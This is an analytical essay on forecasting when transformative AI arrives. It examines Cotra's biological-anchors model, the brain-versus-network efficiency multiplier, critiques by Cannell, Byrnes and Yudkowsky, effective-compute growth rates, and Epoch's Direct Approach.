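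These results support treating inheritance mainly as a head start, and therefore comparing a newborn animal with a pretrained network. But the experiments were small. The video game network had 3.3 million parameters, about 120,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1-405B. The human cortex would also need far more compression than any of these networks got. Shuvaev and colleagues expect their method to scale well, because the minimum size of the artificial genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of units.

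The best reply on behalf of machines is that developers need no genome, because they can copy every parameter of a trained model into its successor, or into a million duplicates, without loss. Shuvaev and colleagues passed the trained connections back to the artificial genome and improved it by gradient descent, which they expected to be much more efficient than natural selection. Evolution could not use this method, because what an animal learns does not rewrite its genes. If developers can build up an inheritance this way, the 1e41 FLOP in Cotra's evolution hypothesis is far more compute than they would need.

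Copying everything may be a disadvantage, because it preserves accidents of training along with useful structure. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes several compression methods modelled on the genome and argues that compression helps networks generalise. A 2026 paper, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, adds that evolution can duplicate a useful module and adapt the copy for a new purpose, and cites a growing body of work applying such principles to artificial networks. If these methods work at scale, however, they will help machines catch up, because developers can use them as soon as someone understands them.

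### Choosing what to learn from

Jacob Cannell, who proposed that capability depends on training compute in brains and machines alike, thinks people need fewer words than language models partly because they can choose what to learn from. A child can ask a question, pick up an object or turn away from something boring, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text its developers feed it, including much that it could already predict. People also connect words to things they have seen and touched, and usually meet easier material before harder material.

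Machines can also choose some of what they learn from. A reinforcement learning system's actions determine what it experiences, and developers already filter training text. Cannell suggested using a small network to predict which passages a large one would learn the most from. The advantage of choosing one's experience therefore comes from how a learner is trained and isn't specific to brains, although choosing well also takes computation.

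### Copies, speed and specialisation

The clearest advantage of machines is that many copies can learn at once. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagined engineers making ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. One copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle, and so on. He asked whether the engineers could then combine everything the copies had learned in a single model. With neural networks trained by backpropagation, they largely could, because the program can average the changes computed from many examples. GPT-3, for example, learned from millions of tokens at each training step.

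Animals cannot split and merge themselves, so their learning rule was never tested for this ability during evolution. The fact that brains do not learn this way therefore does not rule out a brain-like algorithm that could. Byrnes still expected that some things would have to be learned in order, since a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra.

Parallel copies save time but not computation, and the efficiency multiplier measures only computation. Beyond a certain point, averaging over more examples hardly improves the next training step, so it wastes FLOP. For example, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image network in 3,000 steps instead of the usual 117,000, but each step used the entire dataset.

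Machines are also free of the limits that a skull, a food supply and slow nerves impose on a brain. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. Both figures are roughly a million times lower than those for a computer chip. A person who recognises something in a fraction of a second has time for only a few dozen steps in a row, and some calculations need far fewer resources when there is time for more steps. One of Cannell's readers gave the example of finding the sine of a number. A chip that must answer in two steps needs an enormous table of stored answers, but one with 200 steps can calculate the answer with almost no memory.

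Cannell replied that slowness is a sensible design for a brain. On a fixed energy budget, a device can have a large memory that works slowly or a small one that works fast, and he thinks intelligence needs the large memory. He estimates that it would take about 1,000 linked graphics chips to hold one brain-sized network, and that those chips could then run 1,000 copies of it at about human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster. This is a good argument about networks that resemble brains, but it doesn't rule out a different algorithm that needs less memory and more steps.

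Machines can also specialise, which helps explain why small networks can match a bee or a visual area on a single test. This advantage shrinks for transformative AI, which would have to do many kinds of work. The Transmitter lists balancing several goals as a strength that animals have and AI systems lack. A machine that needed this ability would have to use some of its computation for it.

### Cannell's claim that brains are near the limit

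Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as any ordinary learning machine could be, given its energy supply. Part of his case comes from physics. Reliable signalling takes a minimum amount of energy, which he puts at about 1e-19 joules to move one bit one nanometre. A brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, or 1e18 nanometres, and he assumes that each stretch carries 10 bits a second:

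wiring: 1e18 nm × 10 bits per second × 1e-19 joules = 1 watt

synapses: (1e14 to 1e15 operations per second) × 1e-15 joules = 0.1 to 1 watt

He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, which by his calculation is within roughly an order of magnitude of the minimum.

Others dispute the physics. One reader pointed out that a copper network cable carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's minimum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that neurons and synapses are 500,000 times further from the thermodynamic limit than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel.

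The dispute matters little for the efficiency multiplier, which doesn't include the energy used per operation. A brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still run an algorithm that needs a thousand times as many operations as necessary.

His argument about algorithms relies on comparisons with artificial networks. Networks trained on natural images develop features in their early layers much like those in V1. Cannell takes this as a sign that evolution and engineers, using very different methods, found the same good solution. He also argues that networks had roughly caught up with people in how much they learn from data, at least in vision and games:

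- In vision, a person sees perhaps a billion images by the age of 32, nearly all unlabelled. Networks that first learned from unlabelled pictures could match trained people on ImageNet with about 100 labelled examples per category. Looking once at that many pictures would take a person about 40 hours.
- In Go, a professional might play 40,000 games in ten years, and Cannell calculated that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, needed about the same number to reach champion level.
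- In language, he accepted that a brain-sized model would need three or four orders of magnitude more words than a person. He attributed much of this to the poor quality of the text and the model's lack of other senses.

Cannell's figure for Go is wrong. He multiplied 100,000 training updates by 4,000 positions each and got 4 million positions instead of 400 million. At his conversion rate of 100 positions a game, 400 million positions is 4 million games, which is 100 times as many as the professional plays and close to the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Cannell did concede that people learn more from each move they imagine, because they can imagine so few.

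Equal efficiency would not show that the brain is near the best possible algorithm because, as several readers objected, the brain and machine learning could both be far from it. Cannell answered that it would be a strange coincidence for two separate searches to stop at the same level of efficiency. But the searches were not entirely separate, since the designers of neural networks took ideas from the brain, and both kinds of network do large amounts of simple work in parallel. Both searches might have missed methods that rely on long chains of steps.

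Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher quoted in Astral Codex Ten, laid out an argument that the brain sets an upper limit on the computation machines need to match it. The argument assumes that researchers usually find the best algorithm for a given amount of computation soon after they have that much. If the brain uses the best algorithm, machines should match it when they have about as much computation. If the brain's algorithm is worse, machines should match it sooner. Kosoy found part of this reasoning suspicious because it assumes a smooth relationship between computation and performance across very different algorithms.

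### Byrnes and a different kind of algorithm

Cotra used measurements of neural networks to estimate how much data a brain-sized model would need. Byrnes asked what would follow if the brain's algorithm were fundamentally different from a deep neural network. He assumed that people could understand this algorithm, that nobody yet did, and that someone eventually would. He did not fully believe these assumptions and did not try to prove them.

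If they are true, the measured relationship between a network's size and its need for data doesn't apply to the new algorithm. The algorithm would presumably need about as much experience as a person, because it would learn in the same way. Cotra argues that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. That argument would also fail, because a company can't use an algorithm that nobody knows.

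Byrnes also thought that Cotra's penalty of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already the computation needed to do the brain's work on a computer, so it includes the inefficiency of imitating neurons with arithmetic. Byrnes expected the multiplier to fall well below 1 after engineers had spent a few years improving the program. He gave the example of a small circuit of perhaps 30 neurons that produces a repeating rhythm. A programmer who knew the circuit's purpose would replace it with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave. At a middling figure of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the circuit takes 300,000 FLOP/s. Calculating a sine wave 1,000 times a second, at about 20 FLOP each time, takes 20,000 FLOP/s.

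His objection is right for an algorithm that people understand and write themselves, but it is weaker for the systems Cotra had in mind, because training may produce much worse software than Carlsmith's estimate assumes.

If the assumptions held, the multiplier on the lifetime figure would be below 1, so training would take less than 1e24 FLOP, under a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Byrnes thought it plausible (meaning more than 25% likely) that training would cost less than $10 million and that transformative systems would be in wide use within ten years of the discovery.

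A reader objected that Byrnes's whole argument depends on its assumptions. Researchers would also have to find the brain's algorithm before some other route to transformative AI succeeded. This objection is stronger now than when Byrnes wrote in 2021, because ordinary networks now do professional work, though that doesn't show he was wrong about the brain. The brain's method might also turn out to be a tangle of special mechanisms that nobody can understand, in which case developers would have to search for something equivalent automatically, at an unknown cost.

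### Yudkowsky and the shift from evolution towards childhood

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison. He points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy completely differently from brains, and he expects the same to be true of computation. The amount of computation a machine needs depends on how much its designers know, which keeps changing.

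For people who insist on a biological estimate, Yudkowsky suggested a scale running from the computation evolution used to produce the brain, which he recalled as about 1e43 FLOP, down to the computation of a single brain. In 1960, researchers with unlimited computing power but no understanding of intelligence might have had to rerun evolution. Gradient descent searches much more efficiently, and he estimated that it had lowered the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, towards that of a single brain. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a move from processes like evolution towards processes like childhood, in which a learner gets as much as it can out of each experience. Yudkowsky expected further discoveries to continue the move, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

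By his estimate, gradient descent reduced the requirement to about 1e33 FLOP, still nine orders of magnitude above the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. He put little trust in such calculations himself, and called the argument a clever way to get a slightly better answer from people who were making a mistake.

One reply is that Cotra's forecast already allowed for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a steady rate of improvement cannot represent a new kind of method. If it could, he argued, researchers in 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo. Christiano's comparison of chess programs supports part of this. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used, but the old software could not reach the standard of 2015 with any practical amount of computation.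 The relative efficiency of two methods therefore depends on the level of performance, and the same is probably true of networks and brains. A multiplier measured on picture labelling may therefore be a poor guide to their relative efficiency at research.

Another reply is that a new method could need more computation, as deep learning did compared with the hand-written programs before it. Yudkowsky accepted that it was hard to predict when the next change of method would come, but he thought competition would push developers towards methods that need less computation.

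So far, events have supported the direction of Yudkowsky's prediction more than the mechanism he proposed. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but such networks kept improving. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective found no change of method as large as the one he seemed to predict. Ordinary improvements to deep learning made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a gain of about 30% a year. Six years at the higher rate multiply efficiency by about 700, which covers nearly three of the nine orders of magnitude that Yudkowsky's scale put between gradient descent and a human lifetime.

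## How far the factor moves the forecast date

The efficiency multiplier enters the training formula twice, through F and through the number of parameters. Cotra sets that number at about F/30, so her formula becomes:

training FLOP = F × H × K × (F/30)^α

With the horizon H and the constants K and α held fixed, the training requirement is proportional to F^(1 + α). If the multiplier rises by m orders of magnitude, the requirement rises by m(1 + α) orders of magnitude. That is 1.8m at her central α of 0.8, and 2m if the need for data grows in direct proportion to model size. The same increase in a factor applied to the lifetime total raises that total by only m orders of magnitude.

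*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes the forecast as two lines on a graph, a falling training requirement and a rising amount of computation in the largest training run. Transformative AI becomes possible when the lines meet. Coefficient Giving combines the trends into one quantity:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale, so the delay caused by a larger multiplier is:

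delay in years = m(1 + α) / log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

### Which growth rate to use

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026. He used John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI systems speed up AI research. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

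The 3.6 is probably a slip. In the same review, 3.6 is the measured growth in physical computation, which Alexander multiplies by a threefold gain from better algorithms to get 10.7. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be Crox's report card, says that Davidson's model assumed about 2.5-fold growth, while the measured growth was about 12-fold.

Cotra's assumptions were close to Davidson's. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years. If algorithms take three years, effective computation grows 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 orders of magnitude.

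| Yearly growth | What it describes | Delay per OOM in the multiplier | Delay per OOM in a lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 5.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original assumptions | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | Measured growth, without better algorithms | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 10.7-fold | Measured growth, with better algorithms | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

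If Cotra had used her equal-performance penalty of 100 instead of 10, her forecast date would have been about five years later at the rate of growth she expected, but less than two years later at the rate that followed.

### When growth changes

The simple rule assumes constant growth, which is unlikely. Once spending reaches Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy, or about 3% a year. *Takeoff speeds update* expects growth in physical computation to slow around 2030, from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, because keeping up the earlier pace would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to serve customers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also expects growth in training compute and human labour to slow.

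Because growth slows, underestimating the multiplier moves the forecast date more than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 2.2-fold a year after that, and a forecaster expects transformative AI at the start of 2030. If the true multiplier is ten times lower, the date moves 1.7 years earlier, to spring 2028. If it is ten times higher, transformative AI needs an extra 1.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Growth during 2030 provides only 1.03 of these, and the remaining 0.77 takes more than two years at the slower rate, so the date moves to spring 2033.

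Growth in effective compute could also accelerate. In the updated version of Davidson's model, effective compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, because AI systems do most of the research. At that speed, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude would take about four months. The multiplier would then mainly affect how long it takes for AI to start speeding up its own development.

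### The bee study as a test of the rule

Eleni Shor ran Cotra's whole model with a different value of F, so the rule can be checked against the result. Shor replaced Cotra's central value of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second with 1e12, which follows from the thousandfold ratio in the bee comparison. The value drops by four orders of magnitude instead of three because Shor also removed Cotra's factor of 10.

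The median date moved from about 2050 to 2035. The rule predicts a larger shift:

4 × 1.8 = 7.2 OOM

7.2 / 0.34 = 21 years

Part of the difference is because changing F does not affect all of Cotra's hypotheses equally. The table shows the effect on those that use F, before her cut for computation that companies could already afford.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median training FLOP at F = 1e16 | At F = 1e12 |
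|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 6e23 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 2e27 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 6e30 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 3e29 |

The genome hypothesis moves by only four orders of magnitude because its parameter count is fixed, and changing F alone does not move the lifetime and evolution hypotheses. The cut at 6e23 FLOP also limits the shift. It keeps only about a fifth of the original probability, removing much of the short-horizon distribution and leaving the part at higher training requirements. At Cotra's growth rates, a 15-year shift corresponds to about five orders of magnitude in the training requirement, instead of 7.2.

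Using 3.6-fold growth a year would have given 13 years, closer to Shor's result, but only because two errors partly cancel. That rate is too high for Cotra's model, and the rule leaves out the hypotheses that barely move. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the same change in F would move the forecast by only seven years.

Because the comparison was so uncertain, Shor advised moving Cotra's median only a third of the way to 2035, to about 2045. Rohin Shah also arrived at about 2045, but from his own guess of a twentieth of the brain's computation, which puts F at 5e13, or 2.3 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. Scaling Shor's result in proportion gives a shift of nearly nine years, to about 2041. Shah gave his date before allowing for uncertainty about the study, whereas Shor's 2045 already allows for it.

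The corrected count of the network's computation reduces the shift further. Combined with Shah's allowance for the bee's other abilities, it gives a multiplier of 2.5 for the network Shor chose, which would move the median only about two years earlier. The bee study can therefore justify a shift of anywhere from a negligible amount to 15 years, depending on how one counts the bee's other abilities.

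### What a wide range does to the dates

Uncertainty about the multiplier widens the range of forecast dates even when it doesn't change the median. Cotra's uncertainty of three orders of magnitude on either side of 10 becomes 5.4 orders of magnitude in training compute. That shifts the date by 16 years in each direction at her growth rates, or about five years at the measured rate.

Suppose the median date is 2050, effective compute grows 2.2-fold a year, and the training requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the chance that developers can afford the training by 2035 is about 4%. With a standard deviation of six, it is about 20%, and the chance of waiting until after 2065 rises by the same amount. For someone preparing for an early arrival, this wider spread matters more than a shift of two or three years in the median.

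The late dates spread out further than the early ones because growth slows. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds even the evolution hypothesis, in which case she assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century.

Cotra used wide ranges for the training requirement but single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argued that this made the forecast overconfident. Crossing ten orders of magnitude takes 29 years at 2.2-fold annual growth and less than ten at 10.7-fold, so treating the growth rate as known removes many of the early dates. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the median date forecasters now favour.

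### Why the forecast came out late

Long before Cotra, forecasters used estimates of the brain's computation to reach very different dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would match human intelligence in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, expected it in the late 2020s. All three compared computers' operations per second with the brain's, whereas Cotra estimated the computation needed for training.

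Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress, which was threefold a year instead of the 30% she expected. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that development costs fall threefold each year, but attributes this to better data as well as better training techniques.

The arithmetic supports him, though less strongly than his wording suggests. Growth of 10.7-fold a year is 0.63 orders of magnitude faster than growth of 2.5-fold a year. Algorithms account for 0.36 orders of magnitude of that difference, a little under 60%. The rest comes from physical computation, including longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out.

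Correcting that error still moves the date as much as Shor's change to the multiplier does. At Cotra's rates, developers in 2025 still had 8.5 orders of magnitude to cover before her median date of 2050. Threefold yearly progress since 2020 would already have covered 1.8 of these. At the faster rate, the remaining 6.7 would take less than ten years, which gives a date of about 2035. Shor had to make the transformative model 10,000 times smaller to get the same date.

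Cotra spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times less training computation, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not directly test whether a change reduced the computation needed to train such a model. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the large gains.

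However, faster growth explains only part of the earlier date. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters measured growth rates. But in *Takeoff speeds update*, those rates alone move the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The update also lowers the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, which alone moves the date to 2032. Together, the two changes move it to late 2028.

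Crox based the lower requirement on what AI systems can do rather than on a comparison with the brain. He judged that systems available in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from what machines can do is an advantage, but the 2.5% is a judgement based on a few tests and interviews, and the six orders of magnitude are also uncertain. His conservative case assumes 1% and eight orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 1e35.

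This supports an objection in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's review, that estimating how much computation human-level AI needs is the hard part of the problem. The reply also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised Cotra's model, replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation needed. Alexander answers that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the high and low ones cancelled out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. That defends the average of Cotra's hypotheses, but an error in the multiplier would not cancel out, because it affects all three neural network hypotheses in the same direction.

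Other inputs can move the date further than any plausible change in the multiplier. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. At 2.2-fold growth, the multiplier would have to rise by more than seven orders of magnitude to cause the same delay.

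The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that costs had already passed that by 2023. Hadshar also warns that growth rates matter less if the training requirement is low, because developers could then soon afford the model even with slow growth.

### A 2020 factor measured in 2026

Cotra's factor of 10 describes the algorithms of 2020, and a separate trend covers later improvements. A forecaster who measures the factor with a newer system has to start the trend from that system's year to avoid counting the same progress twice.

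Threefold progress each year for six years lowers the training requirement by 2.9 orders of magnitude. If all of that progress came from matching performance with smaller models, which need less data, F would fall by 2.9 / 1.8 = 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 40. An F of 10 in 2020 would then be about 0.25 in 2026. If progress were 30% a year, as Cotra expected, F would be about 4 in 2026.

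A multiplier of 0.25 found today would therefore be consistent with her original choice. Putting 0.25 into her formula and also starting the algorithmic trend in 2020 would make the forecast almost three years too early at the measured growth rate, and more than eight years too early at hers. Estimates based on current language models have this problem, but the bee study mostly avoids it because its network dates from 2019.

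In practice, some improvements reduce the data a model needs without reducing its size, which leaves F unchanged. Others help only models above a certain size, so a multiplier measured on small networks can leave out their effect.

### Forecasting without a brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu introduced in 2023, estimates the training requirement without an efficiency multiplier. It bases the estimate on how well a language model must predict text before a human judge can no longer tell its work from an expert's. The main example is a scientific paper, because a machine that could write real scientific papers might greatly speed up research.

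The method starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of training many models:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B are fitted constants. L − E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text.

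Epoch estimates that a human judge should need 2,000 to 222,000 tokens of text, with a middle value of about 21,000. It guesses that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so the model has to fool an ideal judge for about 400 tokens. If the judge must reach odds of nine to one, L − E can be at most ln(9) / 400, or about 0.0055. By the scaling law, the model that achieves this with the least compute has about 1e15 parameters, trains on about 2e18 tokens, and takes roughly 1e34 FLOP.

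Epoch's estimate of 1e34 FLOP is close to Cotra's median of 3e34 for the medium-horizon hypothesis. The agreement only weakly supports her multiplier, because small changes to Epoch's guesses would produce very different totals. Epoch treats its estimate as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a better route to automated research than imitating human writing. It therefore lowers the estimate to about 3e31 FLOP, which is two-sevenths of the way from 1e34 to 1e25 on a logarithmic scale.

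Epoch combines the requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to get a median date of 2029, with a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2025 to 2084. Much of the long stretch after the median comes from limits on how far spending can rise and algorithms can improve. Epoch says these dates follow from assuming that trends continue, and are not its authors' overall view.

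The method replaces assumptions about brains with assumptions about text. It assumes that the scaling law, which researchers measured on internet data, also holds for scientific writing and for training runs billions of times larger than those behind it. It also assumes that fooling a judge is a good sign that a model can do the research a paper describes, including any experiments.

Epoch's result is also more sensitive to its least certain input than Cotra's is to the efficiency multiplier. Reducing L − E tenfold multiplies the parameters by 10^(1/0.34) and the data by 10^(1/0.28), which raises the training requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in human judges' disadvantage relative to ideal judges therefore changes the requirement by that much, or by 4.6 after Epoch's adjustment. The same error in the efficiency multiplier changes Cotra's requirement by 1.8 orders of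 magnitude. Epoch took its range for the human disadvantage, about 10 to 290, from an internal poll because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognise a machine's writing.
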